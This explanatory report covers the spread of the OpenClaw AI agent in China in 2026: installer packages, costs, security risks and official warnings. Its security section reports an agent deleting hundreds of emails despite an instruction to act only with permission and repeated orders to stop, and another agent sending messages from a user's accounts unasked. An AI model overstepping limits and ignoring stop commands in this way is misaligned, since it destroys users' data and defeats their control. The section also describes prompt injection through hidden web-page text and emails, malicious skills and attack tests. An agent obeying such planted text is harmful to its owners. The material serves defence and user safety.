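WorkBuddy helped users least with connecting a chat app. Tencent Cloud's illustrated tutorials for WeCom, QQ, Feishu and DingTalk cover creating an application, setting its permissions and completing the connection, the same kinds of steps that made Feishu so laborious to set up with OpenClaw. WeChat was easier to connect. Users clicked "Configure" in WorkBuddy's settings, waited a few seconds for the accounts to link, and could then send instructions from their phones.

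The same user warned that it was easy to download the wrong program. The button in the middle of the download page was for WorkBuddy, but the link in the top right corner led to CodeBuddy, a tool for programmers. A beginner who installed CodeBuddy by mistake would have had little idea why it looked nothing like the advertisement.

### QoderWork and DuMate

QoderWork, part of Alibaba's Qoder product family, came out before most of the rush. Qoder (2026) dates the first Mac version to 12 February, when OpenClaw was only starting to reach the general public in China. The release notes describe QoderWork as extending Qoder's coding agent to everyday work and do not mention OpenClaw. Users signed in with a Qoder account and used its credits. Windows support followed on 2 March, and CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* dates the full opening to 3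 March.

The March version of QoderWork runs tasks in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which keeps the agent's programs apart from the user's own. OpenClaw recommended a similar setup to Windows users, telling them to install Linux through WSL2. QoderWork's virtual machine comes ready to use, and Qoder describes this environment as "zero setup".

Qoder published its corrections in unusual detail, so its release notes are also a record of how a package can fail. On 5 March alone it fixed these faults, among others:

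- New users had not correctly received their trial credits.
- Some messages became mixed up when users sent tasks in quick succession.
- The close button on Windows did not behave properly. After the fix it left the program running in the background.

That day Qoder also added a check for processor type that guided users to the correct installer. None of these problems involved a terminal. The missing credits were the most serious for beginners, who could do everything right and still have no way to pay for the model.

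QoderWork added support for chat apps on 26 March, starting with DingTalk, Feishu and WeChat. Users still had to set up a bot and authorise the people who could talk to it. On 9 April, QoderWork added a QR code for creating the DingTalk bot. It could not operate other programs by looking at the screen until the end of May on Macs and early June on Windows. Until then, it was better suited to working with documents and spreadsheets than to operating WeChat, which Fu Sheng's agent had done.

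Baidu aimed DuMate mainly at companies, not at individuals who wanted help with personal files. DoNews announced it on 22 March as the first Chinese enterprise version of OpenClaw for local installation. It included a sandbox (a closed-off area for risky actions), approval of operations, permission controls and support for office software.

DuMate had 6.74 million monthly active desktop users in July, up more than 1,000 percent from June, according to Caixin's *Baidu Shifts AI Agent Dumate Toward Industry-Specific Workflows* (2026). That implies a June figure below about 613,000. The jump came four months after the queues outside Baidu's headquarters. In late August, Baidu added 15 sets of tools for particular industries, moving beyond general office tasks.

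### How much work the packages removed

The next table goes through the steps of the terminal installation. "Simplified" means that the user still had something to do but could do it on an ordinary screen.

| Original step | AutoClaw | QClaw | WorkBuddy | QoderWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type commands in a terminal | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Install Node.js and Git, correct PATH | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
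| Install Linux on a Windows computer | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Answer the setup wizard | Simplified: a short form | Simplified: risk and permission settings | Simplified: choose folders | Simplified: grant access to files |
| Open an account for the model | Simplified: phone number | Simplified: one registration | Simplified: WeChat or Tencent Cloud login | Simplified: Qoder login |
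| Create and paste an API key | Removed, except for outside models | Removed, except for outside models | Removed | Removed |
| Pay for the model | Left to the user after the free credits | Left to the user for outside models | Left to the user after the free credits | Left to the user after the trial credits |
| Keep the agent running | Simplified: a switch to start at login | Simplified: keep the app open | Simplified: keep the app open | Simplified: keep the app open |
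| Connect a chat app | Simplified: QR code for Feishu | Simplified: QR code for WeChat | Left to the user for Feishu, simplified for WeChat | Left to the user, once available |
| Try a real task | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user |

The packages removed every step that required a beginner to understand the software. They also solved both problems Xiaojun met on the customer's Mac, the missing Homebrew and the missing API key. A technician could still save a customer time by connecting Feishu to WorkBuddy or adjusting a skill, but 500 yuan for the installation alone had become hard to justify.

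"One-click" is a fair description in the sense that the user runs one installer instead of typing commands, but setup takes more than one action. For example, Tencent Cloud's WorkBuddy page advertises one-click deployment in a heading and lists four steps in the table directly below it.

Claimed setup times vary with the steps they include. The "under one minute" figure for AutoClaw comes from *AutoClaw by Zhipu AI*, an entry on Product Hunt, a directory of new products. Datawhale allows five minutes for a working assistant, and the Feishu connection alone took two and a half. Tencent said users could install QClaw in 20 seconds, but its international guide gives five minutes for the whole setup. For WorkBuddy, Tencent claims three minutes, while the title of the user's guide, which also covers WeChat, gives ten. The short times are plausible for the installer alone, but the longer ones are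 a better guide to the full setup, not counting the download.

All of these packages require at least a login, so none is "zero-touch", and neither Tencent's descriptions of WorkBuddy and QClaw nor Qoder's release notes use that term. Tencent Cloud describes WorkBuddy as "No Deployment Required", meaning that users don't have to build or configure a server. That is accurate, but readers could easily think it means no setup at all. In June, Tencent (2026) was calling both of its packages "out-of-the-box", which is closer to what they offered.

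The strongest objection to packages is that users give up control in exchange for easier installation. People who install OpenClaw by hand can inspect its code, choose any model and update when they like. With all packages, the maker controls updates and prices, and users of WorkBuddy cannot inspect WorkBuddy's code. Users also need to check that the installer came from the maker, because criminals soon circulated counterfeits.

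For most beginners this was a good trade. They could not have inspected the code anyway, and controlling their own updates had drawbacks as well as benefits. DoNews reported that a major OpenClaw update on 24 March changed the system for plugins, the add-ons that connect it to other software, and that many stopped working. One was WeChat's ClawBot, released two days earlier. A package maker can test such an update before passing it on, whereas a retiree with a manually installed copy would have seen only that the agent no longer answered in WeChat.

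### OpenClaw's own easier installation

OpenClaw's developers also made the original easier to install, but took longer to do so. Their relations with the Chinese companies were uneven at first. On 12 March DoNews reported that Steinberger had accused Tencent of copying data for its skill catalogue, SkillHub, without contacting the project, and of driving up the project's costs. Tencent apologised, argued that SkillHub reduced the load on the project, and offered technical and financial support, and three days later it was an official sponsor.

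An official mirror site for China followed at the start of April. It could speed up downloads, but users still had to use the terminal and supply an API key. In June OpenClaw added native Windows support. This mattered to many beginners because the recommended route had required them to install Linux first.

The largest change was version 2.0, released on 31 August. The OpenClaw foundation said it had only meant to simplify installation and rebuild the browser page, but the work spread to almost every part of the program. According to ifanr, 933 people contributed, 569 of them for the first time, and the project went nearly seven weeks without a release.

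The new installer first checks the computer for existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models. It configures what it can and skips settings that a new user does not need yet. The browser then opens a conversation with the agent, where the user can finish the setup. If the agent later needs a password or key, it can ask for it through a masked box that keeps the secret out of the chat and away from the model.

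This helps people who already use AI services more than it helps complete beginners, who have no subscription or key for the installer to find. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China, so the two subscriptions ifanr names are of little use to most people there. The update also required existing users to move some settings to new formats. OpenClaw expanded its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to do part of this for them.

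### One installer's forecast

In March, one person who installed OpenClaw for a fee predicted that the skills gap would disappear within three to six months, between June and September. Part of the gap closed that same month for anyone willing to use a Chinese company's version, because AutoClaw was available and required a phone number instead of a terminal.

By 18 September, users could install OpenClaw itself on Windows without typing a command. *D4 龍蝦裝起來* (yeelongma, 2026), a guide published that day on a Taiwanese technology site, describes the steps. Users click "Next", grant permission to view the screen and control web pages, and wait. By default the installer puts the Gateway in WSL, the same Linux system that users had to set up by hand in February, and adds a small Windows program for opening and managing it.

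The next step in the installer is choosing a model. yeelongma tells readers to skip it and finish the installation, but warns that the agent cannot even hold a conversation without a model. Readers then register on Google's site for AI developers, create a project and a key, and save the key. Back in the Gateway's settings, they choose Google, paste in the key and pick a model. yeelongma uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because Google's free allowance is enough for light personal use. A reader in mainland China, where Google does not offer the service, would have to get a key from a Chinese company instead.

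The forecast was therefore right about commands but too optimistic about accounts, at least for people who wanted OpenClaw from its own developers. Six months after the queue in Shenzhen, those users still had to know what an API key was and where to get one.

One-click packages can't give users the skills they need to work with OpenClaw. ifanr argues that once Chinese companies had made installation easy, a harder problem appeared, because users of a general agent have to define tasks, design a way of working, manage permissions and fix mistakes.

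## Security failures and official warnings

However users installed OpenClaw, it could read files, run commands and send messages in their name. Attackers could misuse that access through an open Gateway, a stolen API key, a malicious skill, a counterfeit installer or instructions hidden in a web page. The agent could also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting its owner's email.

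*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study published in October, classifies the weaknesses behind reported failures. Access problems, such as open Gateways and agents that exceeded their permissions, made up 35.3 percent, and leaks of private data made up 18.4 percent. One user had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it started sending messages from the user's Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Because these shares cover only reported failures, they probably understate those that users are less likely to notice, such as a copied key.

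### A Gateway open to the internet

OpenClaw's Gateway waits for connections on port 18789. If it accepts them only from its own computer, outsiders can't reach it. If it listens on every network address and has no password, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders.

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw is open to the network by default. An alert from the police ministry's information security centre, which CCTV News carried on 13 March, describes it as open to all outside addresses with no login. OpenClaw's *Security* page says the opposite about ordinary installations, but adds that container images (ready-made bundles for tools such as Docker) are open to the network by default. Shanghai Jianqiao University attributes the open setting to older versions. The alert therefore best describes older versions and container images, and people who ran the standard installer in March probably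 had a closed Gateway.

A laptop at home has some further protection because most routers block unsolicited incoming connections, so a wrong setting exposes the agent mainly to other people on the same Wi-Fi. A rented server has its own public address, so the same mistake exposes the agent to anyone on the internet.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, published one of the first counts of OpenClaw control pages visible online in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). It searched for web pages with the control page's title under OpenClaw's two earlier names and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. At least 30 percent appeared to be on Alibaba Cloud, though Censys cautioned that its view of the internet may have inflated that share. Most of the pages required a password, so a stranger could see the login screen but not use the agent.

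Later totals were much higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses. Attackers could have taken control of 12,812 of these copies. The magazine gives the vulnerable share as 63 percent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. The 12,812 copies are about 32 percent of the total, which is closer to SecurityScorecard's figure.

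SecurityScorecard's February total later passed 135,000, according to an analysis on the website of Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College. The police ministry's centre counted more than 200,000 active copies on the internet in March, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 later that month. These counts do not show a trend, because the organisations searched in different ways and counted different things. Estimates of China's share also differ. The police centre counted about 23,000 copies in China, or 11.5 percent, while an expert cited by Cao and Jiang in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* put the country's share of OpenClaw-linked systems at 40 percent.

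*ASTELD* reports that just over 15,000 copies of OpenClaw were vulnerable to takeover in late March, not far above SecurityScorecard's earlier count. For owners, this figure matters more than the number of copies attackers could see.

An open Gateway usually isn't visible in the chat window, so the owner has to check for it. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' security checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, gives a command for each system. On Windows it is `netstat -ano | findstr ":18789"`. If the result contains `0.0.0.0:18789`, the Gateway is listening on every address. The remedy is to set `bind` to `loopback` in OpenClaw's settings file and add a password of at least 32 random characters. OpenClaw's own command, `openclaw security audit`, checks for this and other unsafe settings and is easier for beginners.

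OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 had a flaw that attackers could exploit even when the Gateway was closed. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains that a single click on a specially made link caused OpenClaw to connect to an address the attacker had chosen and send it the Gateway's password, which could give the attacker full control. Updating fixes the flaw. OpenClaw's version numbers are dates, so a copy installed in the March rush would normally have had the fix, unless it came from an old server template or a file the technician had saved in January.

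### Stolen keys and the 12,000-yuan bill

OpenClaw stores API keys as plain text in a settings file, according to the same university checklist. Anyone who can read that file can copy the key and use it from another computer, and the AI company will bill the owner. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of exposed control pages leaking complete settings files, including the keys.

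The best-known victim in China is a programmer in Shenzhen who received a bill for 12,000 yuan in the early hours, three days after installing OpenClaw. China Youth Daily published the story on 11 March, crediting New Consumption Daily, which was repeating what the programmer had shared online. The story therefore rests on the programmer's own account. China Youth Daily names neither the programmer nor the AI company, and does not explain how the thief got the programmer's key.

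The amount of 12,000 yuan is at least possible. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that two tasks on an overseas model cost 9 dollars, or about 31 yuan each. At that rate, 12,000 yuan would pay for roughly 390 tasks, which a thief running several agents could complete in a night. On a Chinese model, at half a yuan per task, it would pay for 24,000 tasks.

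An unexpected bill may also come from OpenClaw itself rather than a stolen key. Its "heartbeat", a timed check, sends paid requests to the model even when nobody is using the agent, and Shanghai Jianqiao University warns that this alone can contribute to a shocking bill. To find out whether OpenClaw is responsible, an owner can stop the Gateway and watch the usage page on the AI company's site. If usage keeps rising after any reporting delay, something else is using the key.

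The owner should then replace the key. A low prepaid balance or a spending limit protects better because it caps charges even while the owner is asleep.

### Malicious skills

A skill can contain instructions for the agent and code that runs with the agent's permissions. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (Koi, 2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, did the audit with help from his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, or 11.9 percent, and 335 of these seemed to come from one campaign.

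Most of the malicious skills had a professional-looking page that listed a "prerequisite" the user had to install first. Windows users downloaded a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus scanners could not inspect. Mac users pasted a line of disguised text into the terminal, which downloaded a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Another command would have looked normal to someone who had just pasted four from OpenClaw's own website.

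The 12 percent figure is for the catalogue in early February and overstates the risk of installing a typical skill. Many of the 341 malicious skills were near-copies with random endings, such as 28 supposed automatic updaters, and most people would not have chosen skills at random. The largest group, 111 skills, was aimed at cryptocurrency users. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, more than double the earlier number but a smaller share, at just under 8 percent.

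Other counts of malicious skills differ. The police ministry's centre reported malicious code in 336 of 3,016 skills, which is 11.1 percent, though the centre gave it as 10.8. According to Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, the security company Bitdefender put the share at about 17 percent of the skills it analysed. Results also depend heavily on the choice of scanner. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that used three scanners to check 67,453 skill submissions. More than 80 percent of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on just 0.69 percent.

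An expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, advised users to reject any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password. Even a beginner could recognise these signs. Following the advice would have protected users from most of the malicious skills Koi found, but not from a fake weather tool that read OpenClaw's settings file and sent the contents to a stranger.

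After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking those it identified as malicious. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got through between February and May. One had 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for some scanners to examine. Another, money-radar, offered to compare banks and brokers for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and steered them to links that earned its publisher a commission. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

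Beginners were safest installing few skills and treating a "Pass" label as weak evidence of safety. Some of the early malicious skills set up a scheduled task that kept running even after the skill was deleted. An owner who had run one of the fake prerequisites needed to use a different device to change every password stored on the computer.

### Counterfeit installers

A counterfeit installer does its damage before the agent starts. On 16 March, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warned of fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub (*Warning for OpenClaw Users*, 2026). Koi's investigation found that the Windows file in the main skill campaign had a convincing name, `openclaw-agent`, and also came from GitHub, which hosts the real project. Beginners who had read that OpenClaw was "on GitHub" could reasonably have thought that any download from there was official.

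The signs of a suspicious installer were an unfamiliar publisher, a password on the ZIP file, or a download page that the maker's site did not link to. An operating system warning was a less useful sign because, according to Tencent's QClaw guide, Mac users might have to click past one during a normal installation.

CAICT's expert advised users to download the latest version from official sources and never from third-party mirrors. The advice was sound, but in March OpenClaw did not yet have an official Chinese mirror, so users might have been unable to finish the download without using a third-party one. A package from Zhipu's or Tencent's own site avoided this problem.

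Even the real installer depends on components written by other people. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing login for Axios, a widely used JavaScript component, and released a version that installed a remote-control program on Windows, Mac and Linux. Zheng and colleagues report that this version reached computers running OpenClaw. Users could not have detected it by checking the source of their OpenClaw download, so antivirus software and prompt updates were the only practical protection.

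### Hidden instructions in a web page

Prompt injection is an attack that needs no malicious software. The model receives both its owner's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can follow a sentence on the page as if its owner had written it. An attacker can hide that sentence from people, but not from the agent, by writing it in white letters on a white background. According to China Daily (2026), the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that such a page could trick OpenClaw into revealing keys stored on the user's computer.

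An email can work in the same way, and its sender doesn't need the owner's approval code because the agent fetches the message itself. This makes the morning inbox summary, one of the most popular uses of OpenClaw, also one of the more exposed to attack.

OpenClaw marks outside content as untrusted before passing it to the model, but this only reduces the risk. Shan and colleagues tested OpenClaw against 47 attack scenarios, including hidden instructions, and its default defences succeeded 17 percent of the time on average, according to Zheng and colleagues' summary.

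The owner may see nothing unusual until the agent does something nobody asked for, such as sending a file or opening an unrelated site. The damage may be done by then, so limiting the agent's access is better than watching it. A beginner could give the agent a separate email account, keep passwords out of the chat, and require approval before it sends or deletes anything. If the agent reads strangers' web pages, the beginner could also deny it access to private files such as the family's tax documents.

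### Deleted files and emails

China Youth Daily retold the story of a user who gave OpenClaw access to a work mailbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing without permission. It deleted hundreds of emails and kept going despite repeated messages telling it to stop. This is one person's account from social media, which China Youth Daily took from another outlet, Cover News.

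The story is believable because "Do nothing without permission" is only a sentence in the conversation. The model can lose or misinterpret it, while the mailbox login still allows deletion. Shanghai Jianqiao University warns that such mistakes are more common with small or old models, which a beginner might choose because they are cheap. Typing "stop" only adds another sentence that the model can mishandle, so stopping the Gateway or disconnecting the computer is more reliable.

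The first sign of a problem may be a missing file, so the best protection is a backup that the agent can't reach. For the PDFs on the desktop, that means copying the folder to a USB stick and unplugging it before the agent starts. Read-only access is even safer where the task allows it. For example, an agent that can read a mailbox but not change it can still suggest which emails to delete.

### The official response from February to March

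The industry ministry warned about OpenClaw on 5 February, a month before people queued outside Tencent's headquarters. Its monitoring had found that some copies were at high risk of attacks and data leaks under default or poor settings, according to Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026). Many of those who queued in March had probably not heard of OpenClaw at the time of the warning.

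CNCERT, which is under China's internet regulator, issued the second warning on the evening of 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned of hidden instructions, mistakes by the agent, poisoned add-ons and flaws in the software. It advised users to restrict network access, check where add-ons came from and install updates. The warning came within about 48 hours of Longgang's proposal to subsidise OpenClaw, and on the same day that Zhipu released AutoClaw.

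Restrictions on state employees are harder to document. *OpenClaw usage surges UGM expert warns of data security risks* (2026), from Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada, reports second-hand that the Chinese government had banned state bodies, state-run companies and large banks from installing the agent on their office devices. CAICT's expert, quoted in China on 11 March, used milder language, urging government bodies, companies and individuals to be cautious.

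On 12 March CAICT announced that it would write standards for "Claw" products, Cao and Jiang reported. The drafts were to cover the agents' quality and reliability, including whether users can control an agent's permissions and see what it is doing. CAICT was only starting to consult companies and experts, so buyers could not check products against the standards that month.

The police ministry's centre followed on 13 March with the alert containing its counts of exposed copies and malicious skills. The alert also listed 82 recently disclosed flaws in OpenClaw, 12 of them in the most serious class. It advised users to update, keep the Gateway off the public internet, get add-ons from official sources, use strong passwords and limit the agent to an approved list of commands.

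CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a fuller safety guide on 22 March. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the guide advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, or in a virtual machine or container, and never on an everyday work computer. The guide also advised them not to run OpenClaw as an administrator or let it handle sensitive personal data.

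Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what people wanted OpenClaw for. A retiree with one laptop could not use it for private letters or bank statements, and would first have to learn what a virtual machine is. Using a container also carried a risk. OpenClaw's container images, unlike its other installation methods, open the Gateway to the network by default, so a user who chose a container for safety still had to set a password.

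Of these measures, only the reported ban on office devices would have bound users directly, and it applied to certain employers. The warnings of 5 February, 10 March and 13 March and the guide of 22 March were advice. Standards like CAICT's normally become binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. China Youth Daily mentions one binding regulation, on security flaws in network products, but in connection with how the industry ministry's platform handles reported flaws. Neither a private person who ran an unprotected copy at home nor the technician who installed it broke any of these rules.

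### How the risks differed by route

Hosted versions and one-click packages removed some of these risks and passed others to the company. The table compares them with the original OpenClaw on the user's own computer.

| Risk | Original OpenClaw | Hosted version | One-click package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Gateway | The owner has to check the settings | The provider's job if fully managed, the customer's on a rented server | The maker chooses the settings |
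| Stolen API key | The owner's key is on the computer | No user key if the provider supplies the model | No user key unless the user adds an outside model |
| Malicious skill | Can reach the computer and connected accounts | Can reach the server and connected accounts | Can reach whatever the package lets the agent use |
| Counterfeit installer | Possible | Nothing to install, though a fake login page could steal the account | Possible, under the maker's name |
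| Hidden instructions | Can misuse files and accounts | Can misuse uploaded files and accounts | Can misuse permitted folders and accounts |
| Deletion | Any file the agent can change | Files on the server and in connected accounts | Files in permitted folders and connected accounts |

The clearest benefit of a fully managed version is that beginners no longer have to protect a Gateway or a key. A rented server is less safe than it looks, because the customer is still responsible for its settings. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* warns the company's customers that attackers can take over a badly configured server completely.

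Every way of getting OpenClaw left users with an agent that could obey the wrong person. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw, two packages (AutoClaw and QClaw) and three hosted versions (KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw). They found substantial risk in all six. Attempts to make the agents search for accounts, machines and valuable files succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average.

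The easier products did worse on some tests. With the same Kimi model, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8.33 percent of tests on the original OpenClaw and 66.67 percent on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model, which let KimiClaw carry out longer chains of actions. QClaw exposed passwords and other credentials in 85.71 percent of tests.

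These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products. Six successes in seven tests would give a score of 85.71 percent, so a single test could change the score considerably. QClaw was also running Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, while most of its users in China would have used one of the Chinese models that Tencent supplied. The tests do show that an agent packaged by a big company could still be unsafe.

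Packages and hosted versions also brought risks that the original did not have, since one mistake by the company could affect every customer. Qihoo 360, one of China's best-known security companies, left a private encryption key in the installer for 360 Security Claw, its product based on OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Such a key helps prove that a website belongs to the company. An attacker who had a copy and could get between users and Qihoo 360's servers could read or alter what passed between them. Downloading the genuine installer from the official website did not protect customers from this risk, and only the company could cancel the key.

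## Running costs and whether people kept using it

By mid-March 2026 a beginner could install OpenClaw without paying anyone, but every task still used tokens. Huanqiu wrote on 13 March that ordinary users complained most about technical difficulty, but that the charge for each task made most of them hesitate.

### Why an agent uses more tokens than a chatbot

A model keeps nothing between calls, so OpenClaw has to resend everything each time. According to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, this includes standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and skills, the conversation so far, and the results of tools the agent has already used. A plain chatbot also resends the conversation, but it usually needs only one call to answer a question.

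In a sample printout on OpenClaw's *Context* documentation page, the instructions take 9,603 tokens and the tool descriptions 7,997. That agent therefore sends 17,600 tokens of standing material before adding any text from its user.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks the agent to sort the PDFs on the desktop in a 100-token request. The agent calls the model ten times, the top of the range that Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview* gives for a simple task. Each call adds 600 tokens to the history: 100 for the model's instruction and 500 for the tool's result.

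| Call to the model | Instructions and tool descriptions | Request and earlier steps | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17,600 | 100 | 17,700 |
| Second | 17,600 | 700 | 18,300 |
| Tenth | 17,600 | 5,500 | 23,100 |
| All ten | 176,000 | 28,000 | 204,000 |

The model also writes about 1,000 tokens, which makes 205,000 in total. Most of that is the same 17,600 tokens sent ten times. With five calls the total would be about 95,000, in line with the tens of thousands per task that users reported to 36Kr.

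A chatbot uses 600 tokens to read a 100-token question and write a 500-token answer, so the agent uses about 340 times as many. If a user asks ten such questions in one conversation, the chatbot uses 33,000 tokens because the history goes back to the model each time, and the agent uses only about six times as many. The newsletter Tech Buzz China estimates that OpenClaw agents use 10 to 50 times as much computing as an ordinary chat session. These ratios can all be right because they depend on what counts as a chat.

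The sorting job costs little on a Chinese model. *阿里云百炼计费CodingPlan按调用次数、TokenPlan按Credits、按量计费计费方式解析*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to its billing methods, advertises rates as low as about 1.12 yuan per million tokens, at which the job would cost 0.23 yuan. Some AI companies also charge less for text they have processed recently, which lowers the bill for an agent that sends the same text repeatedly.

### The half-hourly check

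By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat calls the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. According to OpenClaw's documentation, one check uses about 100,000 tokens if it includes a long conversation history. Forty-eight such checks a day would use 4.8 million tokens, or 144 million a month. That would cost about 161 yuan a month at Alibaba's lowest rate, as much as 700 sorting jobs.

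Once a conversation is long, the heartbeat checks alone could use up a new Zhipu account's 20 million free tokens in about four days. The owner may not notice the checks, because the default setting does not send their results to any chat app.

Running each check in a fresh session cuts it to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which brings the monthly cost of the checks to roughly 3 to 8 yuan. Setting the interval to `0m` turns them off. A laptop that sleeps at night runs fewer checks than a rented server that is always on. Few beginners would have known the chat commands for tracking usage. `/usage tokens` adds the token count to every reply, and `/usage full` adds an estimated cost if OpenClaw has a price for the model.

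### The first month for four users

The comparison below uses prices from early and mid-March 2026 and assumes each user gives the agent ten simple tasks a day, or 300 a month.

The cheapest way to pay for a model was a subscription. *OpenClaw 接入阿里云百炼 Coding Plan 指南*, a setup guide on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, lists Alibaba Cloud's Lite plan at 7.9 yuan for the first month and 40 yuan a month after that, with 18,000 requests a month. A user who ran 300 tasks a month, at ten requests each, would use 3,000 requests, plus at least 1,440 for the heartbeat. Without a plan, a task on a Chinese model typically cost about half a yuan in March, so the same 300 tasks would cost about 150 yuan.

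Yuan Guoxing, a technology blogger on Weibo quoted by Global Voices, estimated that renting an entry-level server costs 50 to 200 yuan a month and using cheap Chinese models costs another 30 to 80. These are only one person's figures, and he was complaining about the cost when he gave them. Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse Special Offers*, a promotion on its international site in January and February, was much cheaper, with a first server from 10.08 dollars (about 70 yuan) for a whole year. The table uses Yuan's range because introductory offers are temporary.

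| User | Setup (yuan) | Computer or server | Model | First month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs OpenClaw on their own computer | 0 | 0 | 8–150 | 8–150 |
| Pays a technician for a home visit | 500 | 0 | 8–150 | 508–650 |
| Rents a server | 0 | 50–200 | 8–150 | 58–350 |
| Uses a one-click package | 0 | 0 | 0 while free credits last | 0, then the price of more credits |

A remote installation at 50 to 100 yuan would lower costs for the technician's customer to between 58 and 250 yuan, about the same as for someone renting a server. The technician's fee is a one-time payment, while the server rent is due every month.

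The package is cheapest at first, but users cannot tell how long it will stay cheapest. According to Alibaba's billing guide, an Alibaba credit does not equal a fixed number of tokens, because the charge varies with the model and how it is used. If other companies' credits work similarly, WorkBuddy's 5,000 free credits could run out before AutoClaw's 2,000.

The first row leaves out the value of the user's time. Zou Hao, a lawyer described in Xiong's *Raising Claws*, spent seven hours over two attempts getting OpenClaw to run. At a salary of 20,000 yuan a month, that time is worth about 800 yuan, more than the price of a home visit.

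#### What happened to the cheap plan

Alibaba stopped selling the Lite plan to new customers on 20 March and ended renewals on 13 April, so a person who subscribed on 15 March could not renew a month later. The remaining plan, Pro, cost 200 yuan a month, or 39.90 for a first-time subscriber's first month. That person, running the same ten tasks a day, could have paid 8 yuan for Lite in the first month, then about 40 for Pro in the second and 200 in the third.

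Other companies' cheap plans had problems too. watermelonwater.tech's *2026年最新 Coding Plan 选购指南* (2026), a blogger's buying guide, found Tencent's 40-yuan plan sold out. The blogger had earlier recommended a 9.9-yuan plan from Volcano Engine, but many readers replied that its allowance was too small. Alibaba later offered a different plan, measured in credits, from 39 yuan a month.

A subscription protects beginners from surprise bills. Calls beyond the allowance fail without a charge, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Quickly deploy and use OpenClaw*. But the plan has its own key and service address, and a user who enters Alibaba's ordinary ones pays for each call on top of the subscription. A hurried technician could easily paste the wrong key, since the plan's begins with `sk-sp-` and the ordinary one with `sk-`.

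Alibaba's terms also forbid automated scripts and other non-interactive uses of the plan, and Alibaba may suspend the subscription of anyone who breaks this rule. The terms name OpenClaw as a permitted tool, but it is unclear whether they allow it to run unattended tasks, such as a news summary scheduled for eight every morning.

#### Heavier use

Ten simple tasks a day is light use. Yuan thought 30 to 80 yuan a month was barely enough to keep OpenClaw running, and that real work cost tens or hundreds of yuan a day. The head of a technical department told Huanqiu that a moderate user spends tens of yuan a day. At 30 yuan a day, the model costs 900 yuan a month. By the 17th day, the user has spent more on tokens than on a home installation visit.

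The technician's fee soon became a small part of the total cost for everyone except people who hardly used the agent.

A separate computer for the agent was a large upfront cost. According to Yuan, a Mac mini cost at least 4,300 yuan, enough to pay for nearly two years of his most expensive server or seven years of his cheapest. Using a top AI model could cost even more, by his estimate hundreds of yuan a day and possibly 10,000 yuan or more a month.

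### George Zhang's server

WIRED reported that George Zhang got OpenClaw running on a rented server but could not use it as he had hoped.

Zhang had got past the steps that stopped Ami and Xiaojun's customer. A technician could have saved him time, but would normally have left once the agent answered, a point Zhang had already reached. To get further, a user has to choose a task, describe it precisely, connect the accounts it needs and correct the agent until the results are reliable. KrASIA's customer with the unusable skills was stuck at the same stage.

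People who rented and were disappointed also lost more money the longer they kept trying. At Yuan's prices, three months would have cost them 150 to 600 yuan in rent alone.

One person's trouble is weak evidence of how common the problem was. A better indicator would be how many people who had a working agent in March were still giving it tasks in June, but the available figures don't cover that.

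### How widely people used it in spring

The largest user figure for OpenClaw, 20 million monthly active users within a month, comes from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics commentary of 1 April. The figure is not specific to China and is hard to reconcile with the project's downloads.

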